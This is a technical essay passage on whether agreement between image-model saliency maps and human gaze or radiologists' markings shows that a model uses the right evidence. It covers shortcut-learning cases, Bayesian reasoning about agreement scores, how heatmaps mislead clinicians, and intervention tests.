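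*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applies a similar penalty to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so the gaze maps came from a network that predicts where people look in first-person video. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, the average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. A second robot model, OpenVLA, improved from 68.5% to 74.2%. On a physical robot, success at putting a cube on a plate rose from 32% to 44%, and success on two tasks with cups rose by 8 and 10 points.

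The improvement depended on giving gaze only a small weight in training. The 90.8% success rate came with a λ of 0.001. With 0.01, success was 82.2%, about the same as without gaze, and with 10 it fell to 41.6%. Like the results of Sarch and colleagues, this suggests that human gaze works better as a hint than as something to copy closely.

The benefit of gaze training also depended on the kind of gaze. On the LIBERO tasks that test spatial instructions, gaze training raised the model's success rate from 85.9% to 95.5%. Training with maps from DeepGaze, which predicts where people look in still pictures, gave a rate of only 86.3%, and uniform maps lowered it to 57.1%. The benefit therefore seems to come from marking what matters for the action, not from human-like viewing in general. An outline of the object to pick up might work as well, but this comparison didn't include one.

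Of the ten spatial tasks, four improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. One task, picking up a bowl that stood next to the plate, went from 50% to 100% and accounts for about half of the total gain.

Pani and Yang also changed the lighting in three groups of LIBERO tasks. The gaze-trained model's scores fell by 2.9 to 6.4 points, and the ordinary model's by 3.9 to 8.7. The result favours gaze training, and it measures behaviour, which an attention map does not. But changing the lighting affects the target and its surroundings alike. To find out whether the robot chooses the bowl for the reason given in the instruction, a test would have to move the bowl away from whatever usually stands beside it.

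## What can an overseer conclude from high or low agreement?

An overseer usually has some idea of how likely a model is to have the right reasons before seeing any agreement score. It comes from the training data, the test results and experience with similar models. The score should change that estimate only to the extent that sound models (those with the right reasons) score high more often than unsound ones. By Bayes' rule,

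$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{high})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{high})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{high}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{high}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the overseer of the X-ray classifier thinks there is a 70% chance that its reasons are right, or odds of 7 to 3. If 90% of sound models score high but 60% of unsound ones do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. A high score then raises the odds to 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance. The table adds two other situations and the effect of a low score. All the figures are illustrative.

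| Situation | Sound models that score high | Unsound models that score high | Chance of right reasons after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortcuts may lie inside or outside the object | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| The only feared shortcut lies outside the object | 90% | 10% | 95% | 21% |
| Developers trained or selected the models for agreement | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

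In the first row, a low score changes the estimate more than a high one, because the example assumes that sound models seldom score low. The second row applies when the overseer's only worry is that the classifier relies on a marker in the corner of the X-ray. Such a classifier would rarely have a map centred on the heart, so a high score is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the marker. In the third row, developers have either trained the models to match people or tried several kinds of map and kept the best score. Training to match people can change the maps more than the reasons. If sound and unsound models then score high equally often, the score is worthless as evidence.

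An overseer could train some models with a planted shortcut and others without one, then estimate what percentage of each group shows high agreement with human gaze. The less the planted shortcuts resemble natural ones, the less reliable these estimates would be.

### Shortcuts that maps have exposed

Heatmaps have exposed several shortcuts that lay outside the object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that did very well on the same public photo collection. For a picture of a horse, the heatmap of one, a deep network, marked the horse and rider. The heatmap of the other, an older type of classifier, was brightest in the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed.

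The researchers then tested whether the older classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap suggested. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened that classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The deep network had learned its own shortcut, a pattern in the borders of the pictures. Software had filled in the borders to make the pictures square, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) also combines heatmaps from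 many pictures. It adds them up over labelled parts of each picture, which revealed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the pictures.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, in the same way as several published detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the sources to tell positive from negative. The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

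The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, added arrows, or the edges of the image. They also marked the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19. An overseer comparing these maps with a radiologist's gaze would have had good reason to investigate.

### Shortcuts nobody suspects

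These successes don't show how often maps miss a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated this with planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background). The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

To test whether a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to pictures that lacked it. They called it a shortcut model if it then switched to the linked answer more than 85% of the time, and a clean model if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

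When the tag was in the picture, heatmaps of the shortcut models generally marked it, but heatmaps of the clean models often did too. Adebayo and colleagues compared both with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. For dog pictures, the shortcut model scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the type of heatmap, and the clean model scored 0.73 to 0.81. A heatmap that marked the tag was therefore almost no evidence that the model relied on it. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly reports, from experiments with watermarks and image lightness, that how much a feature stands out influences explanations more than how informative it is for the task.

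A heatmap also can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four types of heatmap differed noticeably between the shortcut model and the clean one, but nothing in them pointed to a tag. An overseer usually has no clean model to compare with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training pictures. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that picture didn't show why. Tracing the answer back to influential training pictures revealed the patch.

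The blurred background was hard to detect even for people who knew about it, and some shortcuts have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for these in the data instead of the model, using networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, its property is a shortcut in that collection. A widely available COVID-19 collection had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither.

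Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, people gave the shortcut model a median of 4. With heatmaps, they gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts, and gave the clean model a 4. The heatmaps made people somewhat more doubtful of the shortcut model, but not enough to reject it. The shortcut model's median fell below 3 only in the group that knew about the possible shortcuts and saw scores for how much named concepts affected the output.

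*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective. Even so, an overseer can use the information in an explanation only if a person can recognise it.

### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

In medical imaging, researchers often compare heatmaps with regions that radiologists have drawn. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven types of heatmap on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group did the same to set a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its average overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was 27% lower than the second group's. Its brightest point fell inside those outlines 29% less often than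 the point the second group chose.

The gap depended on the finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% below the human ceiling for lung lesions but 56% above it for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Overlap was lowest for small, elongated or irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is partly responsible. A low score may therefore reflect the shape of the finding and the resolution of the map more than the model itself.

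Support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, are the clearest case. The model detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the brightest point of its map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have recognised the devices from something else in the image, or it may have used the devices and the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues point out that poor agreement can come from a bad model, a bad map, or both, and that the score can't show which. They are most concerned about rejecting a good model because of a bad map.

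High scores can be just as hard to interpret. *Is our attention misplaced?* (Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle) compared saliency maps from two networks with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays and mammograms, and reported agreement of 88% to 97%. The score is the share of pixels on which the map and the markings match, including pixels that neither marks. If a radiologist marks 5% of an image and the map marks a different 5%, the two have no overlap but agree on 90% of the pixels.

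Healthy images raise the score further, because they presumably have no markings. The published accuracy figures imply that about two thirds of the chest X-rays in the test were healthy. If the marked regions covered 10% of each remaining image, an empty map would score about 97%, higher than either network scored on chest X-rays.

Agreement was also higher for the network that missed more disease. On chest X-rays, the transformer had an agreement of 95% and detected 61% of the abnormal cases, while the convolutional network had an agreement of 88% and detected 79%. Zhu and colleagues used attention rollout for the transformer and occlusion maps for the convolutional network, so part of the difference may come from the type of map. They suggest rewarding agreement during training, which would make the score even less informative.

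The human gaze data in medical comparisons can be weak as well. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) reviews 31 studies that combine eye tracking with machine learning in medical imaging. At least nine of them relied on a single radiologist. A model that matches one person's gaze may be matching that person's habits.

A model can also match radiologists on a sensible measure and still be biased. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes Bassi and Attux's system, which isolated the lungs in an X-ray before classifying it. Its heatmaps marked areas that radiologists had identified as potentially important for COVID-19. But the system's results on X-rays from other places differed from its results on the original collection, and Bassi and Attux concluded that the data were still biased.

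### Valid evidence that people ignore

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a model because it uses good evidence that people don't look at. Saporta and colleagues cite networks that predict anaemia and refractive error (the need for glasses) from photographs of the retina, and long-term mortality from chest X-rays. Doctors don't normally use these images for those purposes, so they have no habit of looking at the relevant parts. An accurate network's saliency map could easily disagree with an expert's gaze in these cases.

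This possibility weakens low agreement as evidence. Suppose only 50% of sound models score high, because many use unfamiliar evidence, and 40% of unsound models do. A low score then lowers the chance that the model's reasons are right from 70% to only 66%, compared with 37% in the first example. A low score is therefore more worrying when the model does a task people already do well than when it does something people can't.

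Unfamiliar evidence isn't always valid. The COVID-19 networks relied on image edges because patients' positions differed between the two sources. Testing a model on X-rays from a new source can help to separate a real sign of disease from an accident of the data, but not always. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays from either source. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both sources, a network could use sex to predict the disease and pass the test without detecting any sign of disease in the lungs.

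Whether sex would be a wrong reason depends on the task. It may be legitimate evidence for predicting who is ill, but a prediction based on it would mislead a doctor who wants to know what the lungs show. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

### What human-like maps do to the people who read them

A heatmap that looks right can make a wrong answer more convincing. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI model suggested a finding and the participants said whether they agreed. The suggestion came with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The model's suggestions were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation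 was clinically correct.

Heatmaps helped when a good one came with a right suggestion or a poor one came with a wrong suggestion. When a right suggestion came with a poor heatmap, or a wrong suggestion with a good one, participants' accuracy fell by 4.9%, and they would have done better with no explanation. A clinically correct heatmap resembles what a radiologist would mark, so a model whose heatmaps match radiologists' marks even when it is wrong would pair wrong suggestions with good heatmaps and mislead its users.

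Written explanations were riskier. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was mostly correct, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion than with no explanation. They also preferred written explanations to heatmaps and thought the model with heatmaps was less accurate, although all the models were equally accurate. Kayser and colleagues found the best results when a heatmap was combined with a written explanation and the quality of both matched that of the suggestion.

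*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which maps with no connection to the model misled people. Participants learned to predict a classifier's answers from examples. One group also saw bottom-up saliency maps from the Itti and Koch program, presented as explanations. This group predicted less accurately than people who saw no explanation. Places that attract the eye evidently seem like plausible reasons, even when they have nothing to do with the decision.

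People may also trust a map more because it confirms what they already think. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer scans, radiologists were more confident in the AI system when its explanation matched their own observation, and less confident when it exposed an error. Gaining confidence from a match is risky if the model and the radiologist have made the same mistake. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviews seven studies of medical imaging, four of which found that explanations raised trust, but this is an improvement only if the model is reliable.

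Wrong advice misleads people even without a saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

Heatmaps seem to offer little protection against wrong AI suggestions. In the mammography study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists often looked at the heatmap, in many cases before the suggestion. Yet after a wrong suggestion, 72% of diagnoses were wrong, and the groups with and without explanations didn't differ significantly. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* found that heatmaps made people selecting job candidates rely more on correct advice but not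 on incorrect advice, though their overall performance didn't improve.

The evidence shows that people can't be relied on to notice a wrong answer when it comes with a convincing heatmap, though it doesn't show that heatmaps always make people trust wrong answers. An overseer therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on how the map looks.

### Tests that change the evidence

Intervention tests provide such a check. The table shows how four of them would apply to a classifier that labels a heart enlarged whenever it detects a pacemaker lead.

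| Test | Change to the X-rays | Result if the classifier relies on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence | Edit out the lead and leave the heart | It stops calling the heart enlarged |
| Keep only the evidence | Blank out everything except the heart region | Its answer stays the same, because the lead crosses the heart |
| Swap features within the region | Replace the enlarged heart with a normal one and leave the lead | It still calls the heart enlarged |
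| Break the correlation | Use a test set in which leads are equally common with normal and enlarged hearts | Its accuracy falls to about 50% |

Removing an object from the image tests whether the model's answer depends on it. If the answer changes, the model used either the object or something else the edit disturbed. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the object along with other evidence that was enough on its own, so it helps to remove several suspected cues together.

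Tests that edit an image need a control, because the editing alone can change a model's answer. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, removing an object changed one model's answer to 9.4% of 500 questions when the model answered before explaining. Control edits that removed nothing changed 3.6% of the answers, so more than a third of the apparent effect could be due to the editing. Good edits are also hard to produce automatically. Only 35% to 41% of the candidate pairs in the two datasets passed the quality filters.

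**Keeping only the evidence** and blanking the rest of the image tests whether that region is enough to produce the answer. If a classifier fails when given only the heart and the surrounding chest, it probably used something elsewhere in the image, unless the blanking itself caused the failure. If it succeeds, it may still be using a shortcut inside the region. Bassi and Attux's system received only the lungs, but this didn't remove the bias in its data.

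**Swapping features** can identify which property of a region matters, as when researchers put elephant skin on a cat. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray and found that each marker shifted the prediction towards the label of the X-ray it came from. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

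It is hard to know what to swap. To find candidates, DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the lungs, as real disease would, but it also altered the markers and the image borders. The classifiers reliably changed their answers for the altered X-rays, but that result alone couldn't show which change was responsible, so the separate swaps were still necessary.

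A test set that breaks the correlation between a shortcut and the correct label measures how much the shortcut matters across many images. An ordinary test set often can't. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test pictures usually contain the same accidental correlations as the training pictures, so accuracy stays high and developers overestimate how well the model will work elsewhere. Breaking the correlation doesn't require edited images, but the developer has to suspect the shortcut and find the unusual cases. Because the test measures average performance, it can't show why the model gave a particular patient a diagnosis.

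Heatmaps are still useful for deciding what to test. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) makes separate maps of where a shortcut and the intended evidence contribute to a trained model's output. It then intervenes on those regions inside the model to see whether performance changes.

A model that passes a test for one shortcut can still rely on another. Suppose the overseer sees a 70% chance that the X-ray classifier's reasons are right, a 20% chance that it relies on pacemaker leads, and a 10% chance that it relies on another shortcut. If a perfect test rules out the leads, the chance that the classifier's reasons are right rises to 70/80, or about 88%. More tests for leads can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about other shortcuts.
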